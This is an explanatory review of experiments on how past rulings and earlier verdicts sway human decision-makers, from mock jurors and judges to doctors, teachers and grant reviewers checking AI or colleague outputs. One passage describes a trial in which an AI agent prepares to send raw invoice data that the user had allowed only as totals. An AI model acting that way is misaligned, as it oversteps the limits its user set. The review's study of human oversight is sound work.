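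*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which people saw two similar examples, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The examples made people less likely to accept wrong predictions, and people with this help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Explanations of which features influenced the AI did not have these benefits. One plausible reason is that people who see that the AI got a very similar case wrong have good reason to doubt it now. A review tool could expose such mistakes by showing the AI's original verdict next to the final human ruling on each past case.

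Other experiments are less encouraging. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that the quality of an explanation mattered more when it used examples, and warns that good examples can deceive people. It cites a study by Morrison and colleagues in which correct examples attached to wrong advice misled domain experts more easily. It also cites a study by Wang and Yin in which feature explanations, but not examples, helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. A relevant, accurate precedent could therefore make a wrong AI verdict more convincing.

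Doctors have made much more accurate diagnoses with the help of retrieved cases. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions, first alone and then with six similar labelled images. Their average accuracy rose from 62.2 to 84.9 per cent, and they differed less in accuracy. Average kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.66. But each clinician saw a different set of images, so we can't tell from this kappa whether two clinicians would agree about the same lesion.

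The six images also amounted to a recommendation, because a clinician who always chose the most common label among them would have been right 89 per cent of the time, which is better than the group's average. The two clinicians who had done best alone scored above 89 per cent with the images, which suggests that they did more than count labels. All nine clinicians worked without help first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

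*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* found even larger gains among three novices who read 50 lung scans. Working alone, they got 18, 28 and 44 per cent right. Two months later, with a tool that searched for similar scans, they got 84, 82 and 90 per cent right. The tool also included a textbook and let them narrow the results by clinical details such as smoking, so the similar scans may not account for all of the improvement.

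Neither study shows that ordinary past rulings would help as much. *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, explains that a similar scan may mislead the doctor unless it has a reliable diagnosis, ideally confirmed by something like a tissue test. A moderation team has no equivalent test, so its past rulings are more like unconfirmed diagnoses, and a search tool can retrieve a wrong one as easily as a right one.

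### No direct trial with people reviewing AI

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly varied whether people reviewing AI outputs or agent actions saw past rulings. Chen and Zhang's participants saw precedents, but they ruled on comments that people had written and had no AI verdict to review. The closest trials on AI review tested other kinds of help.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who did and didn't see an AI's recommendations when checking requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond. The assisted group also saw citations supporting the recommendations. Both groups had the case files, and neither received past rulings as a separate form of help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approving every agent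 action individually, letting a model handle some approvals, and having users write standing rules. These rules resemble policies more than precedents because users write them before any case arises.

The trial in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful model for a future experiment. Eighty volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an AI agent. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent had copied raw invoice data into the file it was about to send. The approval request looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what had happened earlier.

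People who saw a basic request approved 55 per cent of unsafe actions. Those who saw the user's instructions and a full log approved 32.5 per cent, and those who saw the same facts organised around the action's consequences approved 24.2 per cent. The difference between the last two groups could have been due to chance. After adjustment, it was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers with the organised display also approved slightly fewer safe actions than those with the basic request, 85.8 per cent compared with 91.7 per cent.

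Hossain and colleagues gave two groups the same facts to separate the effect of the display from the effect of extra information. A trial of precedents could similarly give every reviewer the same past cases, but hide the outcomes from one group and show another group randomly assigned outcomes, the control suggested earlier.

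## Experiments that give precedents to jurors and judges

Legal researchers have run experiments that randomly vary which earlier rulings people see, though the cases were lawsuits and criminal appeals rather than AI decisions. Mock jurors who saw past awards set damages much more consistently. Judges who read a precedent as part of a full case file ruled much the same whichever side the precedent favoured.

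### Jurors setting damages

American jurors sometimes have to decide how much money to award for a person's pain, or how much a company should pay as punishment (punitive damages). Courts give them hardly any guidance on the amount, whereas English courts routinely consider awards in similar cases. Bavli and Mozer tested the English approach on online workers, 5,458 in the first part of their study and 2,521 in the second.

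Each participant read a paragraph about one of two lawsuits. In one, Andrew had a severe brain injury because a carmaker had concealed a defect in its airbags, and participants set the punitive damages. In the other, Emma was dying of cancer because a company had dumped waste in a river, and participants decided what she should get for her pain and suffering. The control groups saw only the facts and the legal instructions. The other groups also saw awards from similar cases, as an average, a range or a list of five. These precedents were advisory, since the instructions allowed participants to ignore them.

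Bavli and Mozer made up the past awards from the answers of 400 people in a pilot study. They centred the accurate sets on the median answer, which was $2 million for Emma and $1 million for Andrew. They then created biased sets to imitate a court that had chosen unsuitable cases, by halving Emma's figures and dividing Andrew's by ten. Some sets were closely grouped and others widely scattered. These were the lists for Emma:

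| | Closely grouped | Widely scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $1.12m, $2m, $2m, $3m, $4.7m | $200,000, $500,000, $2m, $10m, $15m |
| Biased | $560,000, $1m, $1m, $1.5m, $2.35m | $100,000, $250,000, $1m, $5m, $7.5m |

The main measure was mean squared error, as in the luggage example. In the control groups, its square root, the typical error, was about $12 million for Andrew and $22 million for Emma.

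In the first part, past awards reduced the error in every condition, even the biased ones. The biased sets pulled awards in the direction of the bias, but they reduced random variation by much more. In the second part, the biased awards were about three times too high instead of too low. The error again fell in every condition, although two of the reductions were not statistically significant.

### How much a few huge awards mattered

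Most of the error in the control groups came from a few people. In Andrew's control group, 13 of 249 participants (5.2 per cent) awarded more than $50 million, compared with 0.9 per cent of the people who saw past awards. Bavli and Mozer counted each award above $50 million as exactly $50 million, but those 13 participants still account for roughly 86 per cent of the control group's squared error.

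With errors this large, bias adds little to the mean squared error. If every participant had awarded Andrew $100,000, a tenth of the correct amount, the mean squared error would have been less than 1 per cent of the control group's. Bavli and Mozer argue that the distance from the correct award matters, whether it comes from bias or chance. But Andrew would probably not consider the awards more accurate if they were certain to underpay him by 90 per cent.

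Bavli and Mozer had not planned to cap extreme awards, but did so because a few answers, including three awards to Emma of $100 billion or more, would otherwise have swamped the rest. Real juries probably make fewer such awards, and judges can reduce the ones they do make, so past awards would have less error to remove in a real court. But the benefit doesn't depend entirely on extreme awards. When Bavli and Mozer lowered the caps to $5 million for Andrew and $10 million for Emma, the closely grouped sets still reduced the error significantly, whether they were accurate or biased.

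Showing past awards did not always narrow the spread of ordinary awards, measured as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles to exclude extreme answers. The gap widened in several comparisons, mainly in Emma's case. In the control group for her case, the middle half of awards ran from $50,000 to $5 million. The scattered list included awards of up to $15 million, which may have made high awards look normal. In the second part, where the lists were narrower, the gap shrank in every condition.

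Closely grouped awards also influenced people more than scattered ones. Giving them more weight is sensible only if the past juries decided independently. If juries copied one another, their awards would be closely grouped too, so the rulings in a cascade could influence reviewers more than independent rulings that varied.

The participants worked alone and read only a paragraph, whereas real jurors hear a trial and deliberate. But deliberation might not make awards more predictable. Bavli and Mozer cite a study by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman in which 27 per cent of the juries that awarded anything awarded at least as much as their highest member had wanted before deliberating. The experiment also can't detect an error that most jurors share, because it treats their usual award as correct.

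An earlier experiment had similar results. In 1997 Michael Saks and colleagues gave mock jurors one of four kinds of guidance about awards for similar injuries: the average, the range containing 80 per cent of awards, both, or four examples. Other jurors were given a maximum award or no guidance. Bavli and Mozer report that the range, the range with the average, and the examples all reduced variation while changing the size of awards little or not at all. The maximum sometimes made awards larger and more varied. Jurors may have treated it as a suggested amount, which would be a form of anchoring.

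### Why a yes-or-no ruling is different

A moderator who can only keep or remove a post can't make an extreme error like a $50 million award, because every wrong ruling is equally far from the right one. Precedents therefore can't make the moderator's errors smaller. They can only turn wrong rulings into right ones, or the reverse.

Suppose reviewers working alone get 80 per cent of posts right, and that when they see a precedent, half of them copy it and the other half judge for themselves. If the precedent is right, the error rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If it is wrong, the error rate rises to 60 per cent, because everyone who copies it is wrong and so are a fifth of the others. The precedents therefore improve accuracy only if more than 80 per cent of them are right, so they must be more reliable than reviewers working alone.

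Bavli and Mozer's finding that even badly chosen cases help is therefore relevant to reviewers who set amounts, such as those at the airline, but much less reassuring for a moderation team. A moderation team could still gain from precedents if a careful senior panel wrote them or if reviewers rejected the bad ones.

### Judges with a full case file

The best-known experiments with professional judges gave them a realistic amount of work. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The briefs focused on one simple legal question. The researchers varied a weak precedent and a legally irrelevant factor, whether the defendant was sympathetic.

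The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision against the two defendants differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

This is a warning for any review system that relies on written reasons. A reviewer may cite a precedent that fits a decision she reached on other grounds, without realising it. An auditor who read her explanation would think the precedent had guided her. Her stated reason could then constrain later reviewers under the reason model, even though it played no part in her decision.

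The study had only 31 judges, according to Posner and Saran (2025), *Judge AI*. If about 15 judges saw each version of the precedent and their rulings were evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be roughly plus or minus 35 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a precedent effect that would matter a great deal in practice.

A larger experiment, reported in *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), also found that precedent had little influence. It gave 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States up to 55 minutes to decide an international criminal appeal and choose a prison sentence. Each judge saw a precedent from a court of equal rank that went against, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant. The researchers also varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether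 the judge saw a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor.

The precedent's effect was barely detectable. Its estimated effect was smaller than those of the sentence anchor and the defendant's irrelevant characteristics, and its true effect could not be much larger than either. The comparison shows that a precedent, which is supposed to matter, had no clearly larger effect than factors that are not supposed to matter. It does not show that the anchors had a strong effect.

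The researchers found no difference between common-law and civil-law judges in the documents they consulted or the reasons they wrote, although individual countries did differ. Common-law judges are supposed to give precedents more authority than civil-law judges, who rely mainly on written codes, so training in a system of precedent doesn't seem to explain how judges use precedents.

The effect of sympathy has not been consistent either. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the rulings, at best weak evidence that the applicable law did, and no good evidence that a precise rule constrained judges more than a vague standard. The experiment tested the influence of law in general, so its results don't apply directly to showing reviewers past cases,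 but they suggest that the weak effects in the other two studies were not limited to war crimes cases.

None of these judges faced a real appeal or had to answer to colleagues for departing from a precedent. The precedents in the seven-country experiment also came from courts of equal rank. Judges may respond differently to a higher court that can reverse them, and court records provide better evidence of whether they do.

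### Students and language models in the same case

Law students in the war crimes experiment did roughly the opposite of the judges. The precedent influenced the students, but the defendant's portrayal did not. Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and its decisions followed the same pattern as theirs.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran's summary of the study, describes how they tried to make the model act more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always treated them as legally irrelevant.

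They see the model's resemblance to students as a limitation, because if experienced judges are better at their job than students, the model may lack the judgment to know when following a precedent would be unjust. But the experiment did not independently test which rulings were right. The judges were responding to how likeable the defendant seemed, which is a doubtful example of good judgment. A platform might well prefer a reviewer who ignored how likeable a user was.

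GPT-4o followed the precedent whichever outcome it supported, so if the case had one right outcome, the model must have got it wrong in one of the two versions. A reviewer who behaved this way would apply a case base very consistently, including its errors.

In the refund experiment described earlier, a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also tended to follow the outcomes of past cases, but it responded to their facts as well. GPT-4o's results alone therefore don't show that all language models follow precedents strictly.

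### A ruling from another Chinese court

Judges sometimes respond to a precedent. Chen and Li (2018), in *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, surveyed judges from 19 Chinese courts and received 407 completed responses. The judges read about a woman who had killed her boyfriend in his sleep after he had repeatedly assaulted her. They had lived together for three months. Guidance from China's highest court said that a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser may be eligible for a lighter sentence, but it did not define "long-term".

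Half the judges also learned that a court in Henan Province had recently been lenient in a similar case, in which the couple had lived together for only two months. Judges don't have to follow a ruling from a court of equal rank. The Henan ruling came without any reasoning, so it resembles an entry in a moderation log.

| | Told of the Henan ruling | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency provision applies | 161 | 145 |
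| Provision does not apply | 32 | 51 |
| No answer | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 203 | 204 |

The ruling raised the share of judges who thought the provision applied from 71 to 79 per cent. It had no detectable effect on the judges' sentences, even though judges who thought the provision applied generally gave shorter ones.

One explanation Chen and Li considered is that the mention of a two-month relationship served as an anchor and made three months seem long. They cite an experiment by Feldman and colleagues in which students judged how carefully a water company should maintain its sewers. Students who had seen the negligence rule applied to the most expensive precaution demanded more care than those who had seen it applied to the cheapest one. But an anchor that made three months seem long might also have made the judges more sympathetic and shortened their sentences, unless it affected only numbers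 measured in months.

Alternatively, the judges may have accepted the Henan ruling as a reasonable interpretation of an unclear phrase. If two months counted as long-term there, three months should count as well. The provision allowed a lighter sentence but did not require one, so a judge could agree that the woman qualified and still not reduce her sentence. The summary of the Henan case also gave no sentence length for judges to copy.

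Chen and Li then ran the same experiment with law students and analysed 385 responses. The precedent affected students and judges about equally, so the judges' professional role probably doesn't explain the result. But among the judges, those who had passed the bar exam were more likely to follow the Henan ruling, and those who hadn't were more likely to resist it. After the survey, a judge at one of the courts told the researchers that some judges firmly believe past cases have no place in interpreting statutes. Reviewers who are used to working only from a rulebook might also resist if their company introduces precedents.

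### When the first case changes the second

A case can influence how people decide the next one even when nobody presents it as a precedent. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all without legal training. Several gave people two similar cases to decide and varied which came first.

Troop and Lagnado asked participants to decide whether to grant a hospital patient's application to end his life on the premises so that doctors could transplant his organs. In one version he had multiple sclerosis, and in the other he had long-term depression. When participants saw the multiple sclerosis application first, 61 of 98 granted it, but only 39 of 101 did so after deciding the depression case. Most people refused the depression application whether they saw it first or second.

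This could have a lasting effect on a case base. If the multiple sclerosis case arrived first, the reviewer would probably grant it, and her ruling would become a precedent for allowing such requests. If the depression case arrived first, she would probably refuse both. One of these orders would usually produce the wrong precedent, whichever answer is right for the multiple sclerosis case.

Another pair of cases had the opposite effect. Starving sailors in a lifeboat killed one of the crew for food, and participants decided whether they were guilty of murder. In one version, the captain and mate secretly chose the apprentice and killed him. In the other, all three drew lots, and the captain lost and let the others kill him. Participants judged the secret killing more harshly after they had decided the case in which the crew drew lots:

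| Guilty verdicts for killing the apprentice | Seen first or alone | After the captain's case |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 73 of 103 | 81 of 99 |
| Repeat | 72 of 102 | 90 of 98 |

In the original study, the change in verdicts could have been due to chance, although participants rated the sailors' defence as significantly less reasonable. In the repeat, the change in verdicts was clearly significant. The more acceptable case had made the worse one look even worse. The language model in the refund experiment showed a similar effect when given the facts of stronger requests without their outcomes.

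Troop and Lagnado thought the captain's case might have made people notice a fairer way to choose. To test this, they had a prosecutor tell another group directly that the sailors could have drawn lots, but the guilty verdicts hardly changed. Discussing the apprentice's case in small groups did not produce the effect either. The participants may have needed to decide a contrasting case themselves, or the explanation may be wrong.

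These people were responding to cases they had decided themselves, so respect for another person's authority can't explain the effects. The effects suggest that a reviewer could react to the facts of a precedent as well as to its outcome, and that the two reactions might conflict. For example, a lenient precedent about a very sympathetic user might make the reviewer stricter with a less sympathetic one. If some reviewers followed the precedent's outcome and others reacted against the comparison, the average ruling might barely change, and an experiment would find no effect even though the precedent had changed many individual rulings.

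### What could explain the different results

The main experiments differed in more than who took part:

| Experiment | Decision | Earlier rulings shown | Other material | Effect of the rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavli and Mozer, mock jurors | Amount of damages | Five awards, an average or a range | A paragraph of facts and brief instructions | Large reduction in error |
| Spamann and Klöhn, US judges | Uphold the decision or not | One weak precedent | Full case, 55 minutes | None detected |
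| Spamann and colleagues, judges in seven countries | Appeal and prison sentence | One precedent from an equal court | Full case, up to 55 minutes | Barely detectable |
| Chen and Li, Chinese judges | Whether a vague provision applies, and sentence | A one-sentence summary of one ruling | A few sentences of facts and the legal texts | 8 points on the provision, none detected on the sentence |

People may use a precedent for whatever it contains. The jurors had no idea what Emma's pain was worth, and they used a list of dollar amounts to judge what kind of figure to give. The Chinese judges were shown an interpretation of the law, and they changed their own interpretation but not the number of years. Their results don't fit another possible explanation, that precedents influence numbers more than verdicts.

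A precedent with a number in it can also affect a yes-or-no verdict. Troop and Lagnado describe another experiment by Feldman and colleagues, about a musician who had copied 8 per cent of someone else's recording. One precedent held that copying 1 per cent was never a breach of copyright, and another that copying 50 per cent always was. Neither settled whether copying 8 per cent was a breach, but they significantly influenced whether participants found one. A moderation team that illustrates its rules with extreme cases could unintentionally shift its reviewers' rulings on the cases in between.

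Experience may also matter. Judges have a stronger sense of how a case should come out than students and online workers do, so a precedent may sway them less. The war crimes case supports this explanation, because the precedent influenced the students but had no detectable effect on the judges. The Chinese experiment doesn't support it, because students and judges responded alike. Moderators differ from both groups because they may have ruled on thousands of posts but usually have much less training and time than judges.

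The jurors also had evidence from several cases, while the judges had only one precedent. As in the luggage example, a single ruling deserves less weight than the average of several independent ones, so the judges may have been right to give their one precedent little weight. None of these experiments tested whether judges would move further if they saw five precedents that agreed, though this would be fairly simple to do.

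The amount of material besides the precedent could explain much of the remaining difference. A juror with one paragraph, or a Chinese judge with an undefined phrase, had little else to go on. The judges in the war crimes cases had briefs and a full set of facts, so a weak precedent was a small part of what they read. But students given the same war crimes materials still followed the precedent, so the amount of material can't be the whole explanation.

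The two larger studies of judges may not conflict. If the 299 judges were divided equally among the three precedents and about half of each group ruled each way, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups would be about 14 percentage points. An 8-point effect like the one in China could easily be "barely detectable" in a study of that size.

Someone who reviews AI decisions in a queue has more in common with the Chinese judges than with the judges who spent an hour on an appeal. She has a short case, a vague rule and perhaps a one-line summary of a colleague's ruling. A shift of 8 percentage points would change about 800 rulings in every 10,000 borderline cases. Chen and Li did not test whether their judges would have resisted a bad precedent, so a company could not assume that those changes would be improvements.

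## Experiments that show reviewers an earlier verdict on the same case

A moderator usually knows of an earlier verdict on a post before she reviews it. The AI system that escalated the post often sends its own verdict with it, and a user's appeal against a removal shows what the platform decided. This verdict may influence her before she reads any colleague's ruling on a similar post. Researchers have tested how earlier verdicts affect doctors, teachers, exam markers and scientists who review grant proposals.

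### Experts with a faulty AI

In breast screening, AI software can mark regions of a mammogram that might show cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first read the images unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's trade report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The tool had made errors on many of the 60 test cases, missing 14 of the 40 cancers and marking harmless regions in 14 of the 20 normal cases.

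Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time. They may have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find.

On normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' accuracy rose from 21 to 39 per cent. In one of these, the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on that mammogram when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. However, all the readers worked without the AI first, and they may have become less inclined to call women back by the second round. That would have made them miss more cancers and raise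 fewer false alarms, whatever the AI marked, so it could explain some of the 32-point fall.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI while the researchers lowered its accuracy in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

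The AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there meant rejecting its verdict, and the physicians did so more often than not. At the start, they would have done better by copying it. Some of their errors in the last block may not have come from following the AI, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues there. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems would fail so abruptly.

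Teachers were slower to correct some mistakes when they thought an AI had made them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers read that the mark came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI.

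| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who kept the proposed mark would have been 3 points out. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label increased the distance for harsh marks by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. The difference for lenient marks could easily have been due to chance. If moderators behave like these teachers, they will be less likely to correct an AI that removes too much than a colleague who does.

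The teachers saw the same work and the same proposed mark, so the label must have caused the difference. But every teacher saw a proposed mark, so we can't tell from this trial how they would have marked without one. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the AI's harsh marks because harshness made it seem competent. The support for this explanation is weak, because the teachers answered the questions about competence after marking, and on average they rated the colleague's ability higher than the AI's in both versions.

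### How much weight a verdict deserves

An earlier verdict is evidence, so moving towards it is a mistake only if the reviewer moves too far. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time on her own, there are only two possible answers, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, it will be right and she will be wrong in 18 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse will happen in 8 per cent (0.1 × 0.8). The AI is therefore right in 69 per cent of their disagreements, and she should usually give way. The balance changes quickly as the AI gets worse:

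| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% |

At the four levels of accuracy in the heart-sound trial, a physician like this one would be right to defer at the first and wrong to defer at the other three, so her main problem would be noticing that the accuracy had changed. Reviewers of escalated decisions face a similar problem. An AI that is right on 95 per cent of all posts may be right on only 60 per cent of the posts it escalates, and a reviewer who knows only the first figure will trust the AI too much.

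Experiments with planted errors measure the damage that a wrong verdict does. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings, after researchers had secretly moved 30 per cent of the ratings by one category. These experiments alone don't show that people trust the AI too much, since someone who sensibly defers to a reliable system will also accept its occasional errors. Researchers also have to count the correct verdicts that people accept, with correct and wrong verdicts in the proportion that reviewers would meet at work.

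Anchoring is easier to isolate when the reviewer knows that the earlier verdict is random. Suppose a reviewer at the airline watches a colleague roll dice to produce a "suggested payment" for a lost suitcase. If she pays more after a high roll, the number has influenced her even though it contains no information about the suitcase. But if she believes that a random verdict is genuine, it is reasonable for her to move somewhat towards it. The experiment then measures how much weight she gives to verdicts, and researchers need a separate estimate of how much weight a genuine verdict would deserve. The same is true of the control suggested earlier, in which reviewers see precedents with randomly assigned outcomes.

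Researchers can also calculate the ideal response and compare people's responses with it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) did this with 227 radiologists, who gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to combine them.

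This need not contradict the mammography study, because people can give a verdict too little weight and still check less carefully after seeing it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer could therefore reject good advice in one case and skip her own checks in another.

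### Verdicts from colleagues

People respond to other people's verdicts too. In Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*,

In a real competition, 277 medical school academics scored research proposals. Most then saw a range of invented scores, presented as other reviewers', that was entirely above or entirely below their own. Reviewers changed their score in 47 per cent of these reviews, usually by one point and almost always towards the invented scores. In a small control group, which saw only its own scores again, nobody changed a score. Only about a third of the winners would have kept their place if the revised scores had counted.

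The invented scores contained no information about the proposals, so following them could make the reviewers more accurate only by luck. But the reviewers had no way of knowing the scores were invented. Teplitskiy and colleagues explain that, under a standard statistical model, a reviewer who sees genuine scores from others should always adjust her own, unless she is vastly more skilled than they are. By that standard, the reviewers changed their scores too rarely.

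In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, Teplitskiy said that it is generally good to take other experts' opinions into account, but he was concerned that some groups did so more than others. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, although their first scores were as close to their colleagues' average as men's were. The most highly cited reviewers changed their scores much less often than the rest. Revision therefore gave more weight to the views of reviewers who refused to change their scores.

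Doctors who give second opinions often see the first doctor's diagnosis. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 149 specialists diagnosed the same 18 skin biopsies twice, at least a year apart. The second time, for randomly chosen cases, they also saw another specialist's real diagnosis, which was either more or less severe than their own first one. They were 52 per cent more likely to make their diagnosis more severe if they saw a more severe one than if they saw none, and 38 per cent more likely to make it less severe if they saw a less severe one. The pattern was similar among specialists who had said that prior diagnoses did not influence them at all.

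The prior diagnoses also led specialists to abandon correct answers. But Elmore and colleagues showed specialists only diagnoses that differed from their own, so a specialist who had been right the first time always saw a wrong one. In ordinary practice, a specialist who is right will often see a first diagnosis that is also right. The trial therefore shows that prior diagnoses influence specialists, but not how often this does harm overall. It may also have understated the influence, because some specialists may have kept notes from the first round and relied on those instead, according to AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022).

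Exam marking gives an estimate of how strongly an earlier mark can influence a later one. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, had examiners re-mark 200 English and 200 Classical Greek scripts from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. In each subject, two senior examiners each re-marked half of the scripts from clean copies and the other half with the first examiner's marks and comments visible. They swapped halves, so each script received one senior mark under each condition. In Greek, the senior mark was identical to the original for 17 per cent of the clean copies and 50 per cent of the copies with visible marks and comments.

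In English, the first examiners had given an average of 22.1 out of 40. The senior examiners gave an average of 25.3 when they couldn't see the first mark and 22.7 when they could. An examiner who gave the first mark a weight of 0.8 and her own view a weight of 0.2 would give about 22.7.

If the two marks were equally reliable and had independent errors, the best weight would be 0.5. But the first marks may have deserved more weight, because the original examiners had worked under the full quality checks of a live exam, which the experiment lacked, and their comments may have drawn attention to points that the senior examiners would have missed. Vidal Rodeiro offers two interpretations, that examiners can't help being influenced by the first mark and that they see why it was given and agree with it. Choosing between them would require a correct mark for each script that didn't depend on either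 examiner.

### Hiding the earlier verdict

A blind second review, in which the reviewer doesn't see the first verdict, is the obvious safeguard because it reveals disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden. In the exam study, a principal examiner settled any difference of more than 10 per cent of the available marks. In Greek, 4 per cent of the blind marks and none of the non-blind marks had to be settled this way. An exam board that always showed the first mark might have concluded that its examiners never seriously disagreed.

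Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they were marking blind. Blind marking adds work afterwards, when someone has to settle the differences between the marks. Averaging them takes the least work, but Vidal Rodeiro cites an argument that a large gap may mean one marker noticed something the other missed. A third person can look for what was missed.

Hiding the verdict also discards whatever information it contains. A physician who is right 80 per cent of the time would do worse without seeing the verdict of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. An organisation could instead have the reviewer rule before seeing the AI's verdict, and send the case to another person only if the two differ. This catches the AI's errors unless the reviewer makes the same ones.

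Sometimes the organisation wants reviewers to defer to the earlier verdict. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) compared ways of handling challenged marks in England. Under the existing process, the examiner saw the original mark and was supposed to change it only if it could not be justified. In one alternative, the examiner marked a clean copy afresh. Another kept the original mark if the second fell within a set tolerance, such as three marks, so that one legitimate mark didn't replace another.

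An appeals team at a platform has to make the same choice between asking reviewers whether the first moderator's ruling was defensible and asking them to decide the case afresh. Reviewers have to see the ruling to judge whether it was defensible, and that procedure is meant to produce a high rate of agreement. If the team promises users a fresh decision, the same rate could be a sign of anchoring.

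### Asking for a judgment first

A milder safeguard, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to show the verdict only after the reviewer has formed her own view. One group in the heart-sound trial worked this way. Neely reports that it did no better overall than the group that saw the AI's answer first, and that it did worse in the last block, with 52 per cent correct compared with 65.

The trial had only 48 physicians, so the 13-point gap might be partly due to chance. Judging first might not help against an AI that is always wrong, because the AI's answer contradicts every correct judgment and can reassure a physician who has made the same mistake.

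The grant reviewers had also scored the proposals before they saw anyone else's scores, and nearly half of the reviews still changed. Judging first may weaken the influence of someone else's verdict, but it doesn't remove it.

People might also cling to their first answer and ignore good evidence that comes later. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of this with 108 researchers. Some scored a paper and later revised their scores. The trial was designed so that the revised scores would match a control group's unless the first scores had influenced them. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, which is mildly reassuring, though a trial of that size could miss a small effect.

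A better argument for judging first is that it leaves a record. The organisers of the grant competition based the awards only on the scores that reviewers gave before seeing any others, so the invented scores couldn't affect who won. A platform could store each reviewer's first ruling along with her final one. It could then see how often the AI's verdict changed reviewers' rulings and, on a sample of posts that experts had judged separately, whether those changes were improvements. The first rulings would also preserve the private impressions that disappear in a cascade. This works only if reviewers think about their first ruling instead of clicking any answer to reveal the AI's.

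### Requiring reasons or evidence

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* gives reason to doubt the value of asking reviewers to explain why they followed or rejected a verdict. It combines the grant experiment with a second one, in which reviewers saw a low, middling or high range of scores, chosen without regard to the proposal or to their own score. Across the two experiments, reviewers lowered their scores by about 0.76 points after seeing lower scores from others and raised them by about 0.45 points after seeing higher ones.

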